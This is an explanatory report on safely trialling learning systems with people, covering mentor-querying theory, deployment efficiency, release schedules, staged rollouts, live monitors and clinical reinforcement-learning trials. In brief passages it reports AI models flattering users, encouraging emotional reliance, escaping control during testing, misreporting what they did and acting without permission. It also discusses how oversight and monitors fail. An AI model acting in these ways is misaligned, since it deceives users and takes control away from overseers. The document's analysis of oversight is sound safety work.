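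A system can't explore safely by trial and error, because an untried action might be the best one or a fatal one. Plaut and colleagues let the system ask a *mentor*, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The goal is for the system to be almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a smaller share of cases over time.

The system also has to be able to apply an answer to similar cases. The researchers assume that if $x$ and $x'$ are two situations and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

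$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Using the mentor's answer for $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the risk by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot in the same place.

Even this assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues imagine dividing the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that an answer in one region doesn't help the system in any other. If the system asks its mentor about a shrinking share of cases, it never asks in most regions and has to guess there. They prove that in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor never causes one.

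Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm gives more weight to policies in the family that have agreed with the mentor, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep learning. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take that action. Learning the mentor's policy limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

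With enough time, the system's extra risk compared with the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of cases it asks about. The speed depends heavily on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. In the 2024 paper, the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce this to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, these formulas give the following shares, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

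| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These guarantees are for the worst case, and a real system might need to ask far fewer questions. But describing a conversation takes many dimensions, so a chatbot could need a mentor to answer nearly everything and still satisfy the theorem.

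The 2025 paper also covers systems whose actions change the situations they face later. Some earlier definitions of success compare a system with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, a robot car that has crashed gets a perfect score for sitting still. Plaut and colleagues instead start the system and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path, so the crash counts against the system for the rest of the run. They prove that the system can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

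Both results depend on a careful mentor who can answer before the system acts. The 2024 paper suggests that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. That would rule out many consumer products. If Cursor's Tab model asked about 1% of its 400 million daily requests, people would have to answer four million questions a day.

### The guarantees in a real product

All the budget methods depend on a reward that falls when people are harmed. Suppose a candid baseline reply earns approval from 60% of users and a flattering one from 70%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each flattering reply adds 0.16 to the expected budget. A conservative bandit would start cautiously, then move everyone to the flattering reply as evidence of its higher approval grew. Measuring harm separately, as Chittepu and colleagues do, handles this problem better, provided that the people judging harm can recognize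 it from the reply alone.

Slow feedback removes most of the algorithm's advantage over an ordinary A/B test. Suppose a health chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and its developer learns a month later whether the advice helped. Until the first results arrive, the algorithm has to count every trial as a failure, so it can give the new policy at most 10% of conversations, or about 30,000 in that month. The developer could use a faster signal, such as whether the person returned the next day, but the guarantee would then apply to return visits rather than to whether the advice helped.

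The baseline may also be a poor standard. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was reportedly sycophantic, and a policy that stayed within 10% of it could be just as sycophantic.

Finally, a shared budget lets a system offset harm to a few people with benefits to many others. If developers could identify vulnerable users, they could give them a separate budget, but exploration among them would then be very slow. One failed trial uses up the budget from nine baseline conversations with vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, it takes about 450 baseline conversations to include nine with them.

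## How early and how often should a new policy meet people?

Exploration budgets limit how badly people fare while a system learns. A developer can also limit how many policies people meet. Each new policy may have faults that its predecessor lacked, so the developer should check it before release. Releasing fewer policies lets the developer check each one more carefully.

### Counting policies instead of data

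*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure called *deployment efficiency*, which counts the distinct policies a training method uses to collect its data. Sample efficiency, the more familiar measure, counts the data. A method that deploys $I$ policies in turn and gathers $B$ interactions with each makes $I$ deployments and collects $I \times B$ samples. The researchers argue that deployments matter because safety methods often lose their guarantees when combined with neural networks, so the developer has to validate every policy separately.

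A method that needs little data can still use many policies to collect it. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, is one example. It updates its policy after every interaction, so it goes through half a million to a million policies on common simulated robot tasks. ME-TRPO, which learns to predict the results of its actions, uses 100 to 300. Offline learning uses only one, but it often fails when that policy is poor.

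Fewer deployments can still harm more people. Suppose one developer tries ten versions of a chatbot on 10,000 people each, and another tries 1,000 versions on 50 people each. The first developer is a hundred times more deployment-efficient but exposes twice as many people. If one version is dangerous, 10,000 people are exposed to it in the first case and 50 in the second. The first developer's advantage is that a team can examine ten versions closely, but this protects people only if the team does so.

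### Learning a task in five to ten deployments

The researchers' own algorithm, BREMEN, does most of its practice in imagination. It starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment for a fixed number of steps, usually 100,000 or 200,000.
2. Several neural networks learn from all the data so far to predict what happens after each action.
3. A new policy learns to imitate the one that has just collected data.
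4. The new policy practices on imagined runs. At each step, a randomly chosen network predicts the next situation, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any single network.
5. After many small updates, the new policy replaces the old one in the real environment.

Steps 3 and 5 keep the new policy close to behavior that the data cover. Each update may change the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\delta$. In an idealized version of the algorithm, $T$ updates can then move the new policy at most $T\sqrt{\delta/2}$ further from the one that collected the data, measured by the largest difference in the probability they give any set of actions. With $\delta = 0.0002$, each update can shift a probability by at most one percentage point, and 25 updates by at most 25 points. The real algorithm limits only the average change across situations, so the policy may change more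 in some of them.

BREMEN learned to control four simulated robots with five to ten deployments. With the same limit, SAC, ME-TRPO and two offline methods often made hardly any progress. Without that limit, SAC needed much less data than BREMEN but used 100,000 or more deployments.

Starting with a random policy did no damage because the robots were simulated. A developer working with people would instead start from a baseline policy. Step 2 is the harder obstacle, because BREMEN depends on predicting what happens next, and simulated users still predict people's reactions poorly. Matsushima and colleagues also assume that the software can compute the reward in any situation, which is seldom possible when the reward is a person's judgment.

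### The fewest deployments that can work

In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) proved that even a better algorithm can't always learn everything from one large deployment when interactions have many steps.

Updating a policy between deployments can greatly reduce the number of people it needs to learn from. Suppose a medical treatment has 12 stages with ten options each, and patients continue to the next stage only if they receive the one option that works. A clinic gives 1,000 patients random options. About 100 get past the first stage, ten past the second and one past the third, so the clinic learns roughly three stages. In a second deployment, it can use the right options for those stages and explore the next three. At that rate, it needs about four deployments to learn the whole treatment. Learning all 12 stages in a single deployment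 would take about a trillion patients.

Adding patients to each deployment helps surprisingly little. With 10,000 patients in each, the clinic learns about four stages at a time and still needs three deployments. A clinic that gives every patient in a deployment the same options might need over 100 deployments, because it tests only one new option at a time.

The general result concerns *linear Markov decision processes*, in which the reward and the probability of each next situation are linear functions of $d$ known features of the current situation and action. An interaction lasts $H$ steps, and the developer collects $N$ interactions per deployment. $N$ must be the same each time, fixed in advance, and no more than a polynomial function of quantities such as $d$ and $H$, which rules out the trillion patients. If policies may choose at random, the number of deployments needed in the worst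 case is at least

$$K \ge C\,\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Multiplying $N$ by $d$ adds only one to the denominator. If every deployed policy must be deterministic, always making the same choice in the same circumstances, the minimum grows in proportion to $dH$.

*Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) gives an algorithm that needs only $H$ deployments, close to this minimum, and explores one step of the interaction in each. The result assumes that at every step, some policy can produce situations that vary in all the directions the features describe. The algorithm collects its data without using any reward, and can afterwards compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward of the permitted form. A developer who realized that approval was the wrong target could therefore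 choose another without collecting more data from people, as long as the features captured what mattered.

However, the algorithm can collect a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it collects up to $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ interactions, where $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. With ten features, ten steps and a shortfall of one point out of a possible ten, the bound is ten million interactions. All of these interactions are used for exploration, and the theorem doesn't limit how badly the exploring policies may treat people.

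Qiao and Wang also show that no algorithm with the best possible regret can be deployment-efficient in this sense. Intuitively, this is because batches must be equal, so with ten deployments, a tenth of all participants meet the first policy, which the developer chose before learning anything. A developer can expose fewer people to that policy by making the first batch small and later ones larger, as in the doubling phases of Zhu and Kveton's design. But the proofs exclude such schedules, because Huang and colleagues had in mind organizations that need a long time to prepare each policy and can gather a lot of data once it is running.

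These results are about long interactions. If a chatbot gives one reply and the conversation ends, $H = 1$, and the theorem for random policies imposes no real minimum. Developers who train on single replies still return to people because reward models become unreliable on replies unlike those people have judged.

### The schedules developers have used

Actual schedules range from continuous updates during training to separate rounds of tens of thousands of sessions.

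| Project | Schedule | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text models, 2019 | Policy trained continuously, with labels arriving after about 30 minutes | Paid labelers |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | New policies about once a week for five weeks | Paid crowdworkers |
| DeepMind's tower-building agent, 2022 | Two rounds, of 55,000 and 66,000 sessions | People giving instructions in a simulated house |
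| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours per checkpoint | Ordinary users |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | About five hours per checkpoint | Ordinary users |

OpenAI's project had a 30-minute delay between generating a sample and getting its label back. This left little time to check the labels and was one reason the team came to prefer batches. Because human labels are expensive, there would never be very many, so it was practical to retrain from the original GPT-2 model after each batch.

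Anthropic followed a similar plan. Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons from their weekly policies and trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the last one. Serving several models at once also let them measure progress directly, because crowdworkers were choosing between replies from older and newer models.

DeepMind tested the cycle on a single task. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people held 55,000 sessions with an agent that had learned only by imitation, asking it to build towers, for example from particular objects or in a particular place. DeepMind used human judgments of those sessions to train a reward model, and used the reward model to train an improved agent. People then held 66,000 more sessions with that agent, which DeepMind used to train a second. Each round produced a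 better agent, and the second improved agent scored higher than human players on a set of recorded tower-building situations. If the sessions lasted the project's usual five minutes, people spent about 4,600 hours with the first policy before meeting the next. Two deployments were evidently enough for this narrow task, though the agent had already learned basic skills from human players.

Restarting from an earlier model, as these teams did or recommended, has a safety advantage because the next policy can inherit bad behavior from the previous one only through the data. Cursor updates the existing model's parameters in each cycle, so bad behavior can also persist in the parameters.

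Cursor releases checkpoints so often because Jackson and colleagues train Tab and Composer on on-policy data, which goes out of date after one or a few training steps. At five hours per cycle, Composer could go through about 1,750 cycles a year, compared with 52 on a weekly schedule. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps. They also need billions of word fragments from user interactions per cycle because the signal is noisy. The schedule is possible because most users respond to Composer's edits within an hour.

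The company A/B tested an improved Composer 1.5 in Auto, where Cursor chooses the model for the user. Response delays fell by 10.3%, in addition to the 2–3% improvements in lasting edits and dissatisfied messages described earlier.

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. More importantly, the test only compares a newer model with an older one. It shows that the process produced a model that did better on these measures, but not that the process needed a five-hour schedule, because the test didn't include a slower one. It also doesn't show how users fared with any weaker checkpoints along the way.

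### When harm takes longer than the next release

A training loop can run as fast as its reward arrives, but harm may take much longer to show. Suppose a Composer checkpoint writes code that passes its tests and then corrupts a customer's records 48 hours later. If a new checkpoint ships every five hours, nine more ship before anyone knows, the last of them at hour 45. The same calculation for other schedules gives these numbers of later releases:

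| Time between releases | Harm appears after 48 hours | Harm appears after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 23 | 359 |
| 5 hours | 9 | 143 |
| 1 week | 0 | 4 |

The faster schedule may expose no more people before the fault is discovered. On a weekly schedule, the faulty version would also run for the full 48 hours, and on the five-hour schedule a later checkpoint might remove the fault. But the faster schedule makes the fault harder to undo, because all nine later checkpoints descend from the faulty one and may share its fault. To be safe, the engineers would have to go back to the version before it, discard ten updates, and decide what to do with two days of data that suspect policies helped to create. On the weekly schedule, they would discard one update.

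Frequent releases also give faults more chances to get past testing. If one release in 1,000 has a serious fault that automated tests miss, a company that releases every five hours has an 83% chance of shipping at least one such release within a year. With weekly releases, the chance is 5%. The real difference is probably smaller because a checkpoint trained for five hours changes less than one trained for a week.

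But small changes are hard to detect. Suppose satisfaction falls from 70% to 60% over 20 checkpoints, or about four days, losing half a percentage point at each checkpoint. An A/B test between neighboring checkpoints would need about 130,000 people in each group to detect that loss, compared with 350 for the full ten-point drop. Automated tests that look only for a significant decline from the previous version have the same weakness. Comparing each checkpoint with one fixed older version would reveal the decline much sooner.

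Feedback will slow down as agents take on longer tasks, and Jackson and colleagues are adapting their training to this. But a user who approves a finished program after a few hours may still not discover a security flaw in it for weeks.

### The dispute over iterative deployment

The larger dispute is over public releases, which are usually months apart. OpenAI's policy of *iterative deployment* means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. OpenAI argues that real use reveals problems no test foresees, and that it is better to find them while systems are weak and the stakes are low. The company has long held this view. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, submitted in June 2023, Altman discussed learning from deployment as part of deployment safety. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that gradual release is the best way to make AI systems safe,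 because it lets society adapt and developers learn from experience.

There is good evidence that tests miss problems. OpenAI's replay of old conversations, for example, failed to predict that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance more often than its predecessor. Users also noticed ChatGPT's flattery within a day of the April 2025 update, though the company's formal tests had not caught it. OpenAI would not have gotten those users' reactions by keeping the update private for another year.

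The same update also shows the risk of finding faults through a public release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, so a mistake could affect a very large number of people. The first people to encounter a fault also benefit little from the repair, since it comes after the harm. An early release to a few thousand people, rather than to everyone, could have produced many of the same complaints, and OpenAI later promised trial phases with volunteers.

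David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in 2026 and criticized the policy in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over," according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his main argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

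Defenders of iterative deployment can accept the first half of that argument, because finding failures is the method's purpose. They disagree with Robinson about whether safeguards improve faster than the stakes rise. Suppose each generation of models fails half as often as the last, but each failure does three times as much damage. Expected harm then grows by 50% per generation, even though the company is learning quickly. If the damage per failure grew by only 50%, expected harm would fall by 25%. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to settle the disagreement, and a few disasters could do more harm than a long series of small fixes prevents.

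Robinson also blames the pace of work. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he says the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wants AI companies to adopt the slow planning and layers of backup that nuclear plants use, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. This criticizes how companies practice iterative deployment as much as the idea itself. A company could release gradually and still wait to understand each release before making the next, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Constantin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow down and that Altman supports the plan.

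Altman has also said that the world will have to accept some risks for the sake of AI's benefits and users' freedom to choose, according to Сергеева's article on a Russian business site, *Глава OpenAI призвал принять негативные последствия использования ИИ*. The appeal to choice is strongest for adults who know what they are using. It is weaker for a pupil whose school assigns the software, and it doesn't cover people who never used the product but are harmed by it.

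Trial and error works worst when harm can't be undone, because the developer learns the lesson too late to apply it. Robinson's essay cites a warning by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. As the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Christiano sees a real risk that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. Robinson therefore wants new scientific methods for ensuring that models act safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much stronger systems. He also points to OpenAI agents that escaped control during testing. Delaying the public release would not have prevented that failure, because the agents did their damage before any release.

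The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had recently done so with a model planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) describes how the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these faults without releasing the model to the general public, so at least some serious problems can be found before users encounter them. The decision to cancel was also easier than the one in April 2025, when the formal results looked good and only a few testers felt that something was wrong.

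## How is a live trial limited, watched and stopped?

A policy can pass every offline test and still harm people, so a careful developer tries it on a few people at a time and plans in advance how to stop it. Hospitals have the most detailed procedures for this, because a wrong dose can kill a patient. Software companies use a looser version.

### Stages of exposure

A cautious release has four stages:

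1. **Shadow running.** The new policy receives the same live requests as the current one, but the software stores its answers without showing them to anyone.
2. **Volunteers.** A small group of people who know that the policy is new try it and report problems.
3. **A small random share.** The developer runs an A/B test that gives the new policy to perhaps 1% of users.
4. **Wider release.** The developer raises the share in steps and checks the results at each.

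Shadow running reveals crashes, slow responses and disagreements with the current policy. It resembles replaying old conversations, but it uses current requests and the product's own software. Using the product's own software helps because OpenAI's largest replay error came mostly from test software that differed from the real product. Shadow running can't show how people would respond to the new policy's answers, since they see only the current policy's. If the new policy can act, for example by sending an email, the software has to block those actions.

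Volunteers can explain what is wrong, which researchers can't learn from clicks. A fault that affects one person in 20 will almost certainly affect someone in a group of 100, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of doing so. Volunteers also aren't typical users. Meta's BlenderBot, for example, met far less hostility in its small pilot than in its public release.

A random 1% of a product's million users is 10,000 people, enough to detect a fall in satisfaction from 70% to 68%. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three in 10,000 on its rate. But these people often don't know they are in a trial, and some may be vulnerable.

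Wider release can reveal rarer faults, but only if the developer waits long enough at each step. A developer who starts at 1% of users and doubles the share every day reaches everyone within a week, so any harm that takes longer to appear will do so only after everyone has the new version. ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 went from its first users to all of them in about a day. Keeping a small random group on the old version for several months would help reveal slower harms.

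### Safeguards during contact

Restricting a policy's actions limits the damage it can do. A program that only decides whether to send a prewritten reminder can annoy people, but it can't invent medical advice. An *output filter* checks each reply and blocks those that look harmful. Filters miss some, and about 1% of the BlenderBot replies that passed Meta's filters were still inappropriate. A *fallback policy*, usually a simpler or better understood one such as the previous version of a chatbot, takes over when the new policy fails.

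Some monitors check the person's messages for signs of trouble. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coach that people use between therapy sessions. A separate language model reads each conversation as it happens and looks for distress, references to self-harm and needs that the coach can't meet. If the concern is mild, the system checks on the client and offers resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and alerts the client's therapist, who can also switch the coach off.

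Such a monitor has to be very accurate because emergencies are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, and the monitor detects 90% of emergencies but also flags 1% of ordinary conversations. In 350,000 conversations, the number in the paper's title, it would catch 315 emergencies, miss 35 and raise about 3,500 false alarms. Therapists may stop reading the alarms carefully if 11 in 12 are false. A monitor that looks for distress can also miss harm that the client enjoys, such as flattery.

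A person can also supervise the policy directly. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how DeepMind tried this in its simulated house. One person gave the agent instructions while another, the *co-pilot*, watched from the agent's viewpoint. When the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took control, finished the task and handed control back. During a takeover, the software suppressed the agent's own movements and words and fed it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own, so that the agent could carry on consistently afterwards.

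These takeovers provided useful data because they showed how to correct the agent where it was weakest. DeepMind also used them to find situations for its standard tests. But the method needs one attentive person for every session, and it works best when mistakes unfold slowly. In a text conversation, a supervisor who steps in after a reply appears can't stop the user from reading it.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a physician watched live as real patients held 100 conversations with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. The grounds for stopping a conversation were immediate danger, emotional distress, potential clinical harm or a request from the patient. No conversation had to be stopped, but by the rule of three, up to about 3% of such conversations might still need stopping. The study also included no patients whom staff sent to emergency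 care, so it doesn't show how AMIE handles the most dangerous cases.

### Letting any rater stop training

In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect can pull the Andon cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the assembly line. OpenAI suggested in 2019 that labelers should have something similar, after the reversed-sign bug. Labelers could not correct that bug through their ratings, but a stop button would have bypassed the reward.

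A false alarm does little harm when a small team of paid raters is working on an experimental model, since the researchers lose at most a few hours of training. False alarms matter more with more raters. If each rater presses the stop button by mistake once in 1,000 days, a team of 50 will stop training about once every 20 days, and 10,000 raters will do so almost every day. On a public website, some users would also press it for fun. The developer could require reports from several people before stopping, but this would delay the response to a real fault.

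The button also works only if raters recognize the fault. OpenAI's labelers probably would not have stopped the summarization model that copied whole sentences, because they preferred its summaries.

### A trial of a learning algorithm

Researchers usually have to register a clinical trial's treatment in advance so that others know exactly what was tested. This is difficult when the treatment is an algorithm that keeps learning during the trial. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers handled this problem for Oralytics, a program that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. They kept the algorithm's learning method fixed. Participants received a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day the algorithm decided whether the app should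 send an encouraging message.

The team began with records from an earlier study of how 32 people brushed their teeth over 28 days without any messages, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022). *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pilot with ten people followed in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people, each taking part for 70 days. About five people joined every two weeks, so a fault in the first weeks could have affected only a few.

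Before the main trial, the researchers fixed the information the algorithm could use, the reward and the weekly update schedule. The reward was brushing quality minus a penalty for sending messages too often. They also kept the probability of sending a message within set limits. This prevented the algorithm from always or never sending one, and kept the data useful for comparing the two choices. Each day, staff checked how many messages each participant had received and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low.

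The team graded faults by how urgently someone had to respond. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, explain the system:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | The fault harms participants' experience or ruins the data | Someone receives far too many messages |
| Yellow | The algorithm can't learn or adapt to the person | Sensor data fail to arrive |
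| Green | Later analysis will be wrong unless someone records the fault | The algorithm crashes and restarts |

A fallback can turn a red fault into a yellow one. If the algorithm's server fails, for example, participants might receive no messages at all. To prevent this, the algorithm made a new 70-day schedule for each participant every morning, and the app saved it. During the trial, the researchers used three fallbacks:

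| Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server was down for two days in November and two in January | 23 in November, 24 in January | The app followed its last saved schedule |
| The algorithm could not read its database on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | The software sent each message with 50% probability |
| Data on app use were missing on eight days | 1 each day | The algorithm did not learn from the affected records |

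Choosing at random is a reasonable fallback when the worst result is an unnecessary reminder. It would be indefensible for a drug.

By spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red faults. That is only limited reassurance, because a fault's grade depended partly on which program caused it. Staff once noticed that only a few participants had messages scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had run before it received all the schedules and had sent some participants blank ones. The team fixed the fault on the next business day and graded it green, although some participants had been left without messages.

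The same researchers helped run MiWaves, a trial of a program to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without passing this information to the algorithm, so some people received decisions meant for others. Engineers fixed this within a day. Later, the server twice ran short of memory and parts of the system crashed. The team added an automatic check for low memory only after that.

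### What the monitors did not measure

An engineering error in Oralytics also made the records of seven participants unusable. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), excluded ten participants because they had received messages outside their 70-day period. Under the team's definition, failing to recognize that someone has finished the trial is a red fault, but the 2024 table of faults does not include this problem.

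Gullapalli and colleagues also found that many messages came too late. The app timed them by the usual brushing times participants had reported before the trial. In 1,808 half-day periods, a participant both received a message and brushed, and in 47.6% of these the brushing came first. About 860 of the 3,319 messages analyzed therefore arrived too late to affect that brushing. Staff had monitored the number of messages, which included late ones.

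Even so, the algorithm seems to have learned that messages help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has received few messages and hasn't opened the app. Trella and colleagues supported this finding by comparing the algorithm's estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which messages had no effect in the situation being tested. Another apparent finding, about messages in the morning, was probably due to chance.

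A fixed design makes a trial easier to replicate but can leave a fault in place until the next trial. In a new randomized trial, the software predicts each person's brushing time and adjusts as habits change. Among the first 20 people to finish, 59% of the times the software chose fell within the three hours before brushing, compared with 49% of the times people had reported.

### Insulin doses under a doctor's supervision

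Insulin is much riskier, because too large a dose can lower a patient's blood sugar to a dangerous level. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a dosing system called RL-DITR in stages. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The system learned to predict blood sugar and practiced on those predictions, but training penalized it for departing from the doses doctors had chosen.

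| Stage | Patients | Who received the system's doses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 40 | Nobody | Doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones |
| Old cases from another hospital | 45 | Nobody | Experts preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of comparisons |
| Bedside review | 20 | Patients whose doctors adopted the plan | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans at a second review |
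| Trial | 16 | All patients, if the doctor agreed | Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |

In the trial, a doctor checked the doses twice a day for up to five days and could reject any, and doctors adopted 90.2% of them. The share of time that patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while the share below the range hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

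With only 16 patients, that last result can't rule out severe episodes in as many as 17% of patients. The trial also had no comparison group, and people admitted to a hospital to control their blood sugar would probably improve under ordinary care. The patients wore continuous glucose sensors, but the researchers switched off the alarms and did not use the readings to guide treatment, so safety during the trial depended largely on seven finger-prick tests a day.

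*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by several of the same researchers, this time with a comparison group. They randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to an AI dosing system called iNCDSS or to senior doctors. Over five days, blood sugar was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the doctors. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the system if it was no more than six percentage points worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the system met that standard. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

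Both trials tested an AI system together with a doctor. The few doses that doctors rejected may have been the dangerous ones, so the results don't show what would happen without supervision.

The supervision may also weaken over time. In the RL-DITR bedside review, doctors adopted more of the plans after working with the system for at least two weeks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to growing trust. In the later trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Ying and colleagues treat this as a sign that the system is useful, but it could also mean that doctors had stopped looking closely. Researchers could test this by adding a few deliberately bad doses to a simulated list and counting how many the doctors reject.

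### Deciding when to stop

Researchers check results during a trial because waiting until the end could expose more people to a bad policy. But each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If two policies are equally good and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. If each test used separate data, it would be $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$. The actual chance is lower because each check includes all the earlier data, so the results are correlated. The correlation between the results at checks $j < k$ is $\sqrt{j/k}$, which is 0.89 for the last two of five.

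Trials therefore set a stricter threshold for each check. The two best-known designs keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% but divide it differently. A trial stops if the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large when the policies are equally good) is below these thresholds:

| Check | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
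| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs about 23% more people than one with a single test. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs only about 3% more. The earlier example A/B test, with 350 people per group, would need about 430 per group under Pocock's design or 360 under O'Brien–Fleming.

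These thresholds suit claims that a new policy is better. A safety rule can reasonably stop a trial on weaker evidence. Suppose that at the second check, 98 of 140 people are satisfied with the old policy and 82 of 140 with the new one. The two-sided p-value is about 4.6%, so neither design would stop the trial. A developer could add a separate rule that withdraws the new policy if, at any check, a one-sided test finds it worse at the 5% level. This rule would stop the trial here, because the one-sided p-value is about 2.3%. It would also wrongly withdraw about 13% of policies that are just as good as the old one. A false alarm delays an improvement, but protecting people from a harmful policy is often worth that delay.

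For rare, serious harms, it is simpler to count cases. Suppose 1% of patients have a severe reaction under ordinary care, and 75 patients will receive a new dosing policy:

| Pause the trial after | Chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a pause if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 17% | 89% |
| 3 cases | 4% | 73% |

Staff can check the number of cases after every patient without raising the false-alarm rate, because that number can only go up. The rule works only if staff recognize each case.

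### Who makes the decision

People who have spent years on a treatment may find reasons to continue a trial that is going badly. Many clinical trials therefore give interim results to a *data and safety monitoring board*, usually made up of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. The board can see which group is doing better, while the researchers can't, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Hiding these results from the researchers also prevents the results from influencing whom they enroll or how they judge outcomes. By contrast, the managers who approved ChatGPT's flattering update worked for the company that built it.

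Trella and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm needs monitoring beyond these established methods, because a fault can affect future treatment as well as current treatment. Periodic board review can also be too slow. If a board met every three months, a company that released a checkpoint every five hours would release more than 400 between meetings. The board could still set the stopping rules in advance and have software apply them.

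Stopping a trial also requires a plan for what happens next. A hospital can hand dosing back to a doctor, but a chatbot's users may rely on the version the company withdraws. A rollback only affects what people encounter from then on, so it doesn't reverse a dose a patient has already received or repair a friendship someone ended on a chatbot's advice.

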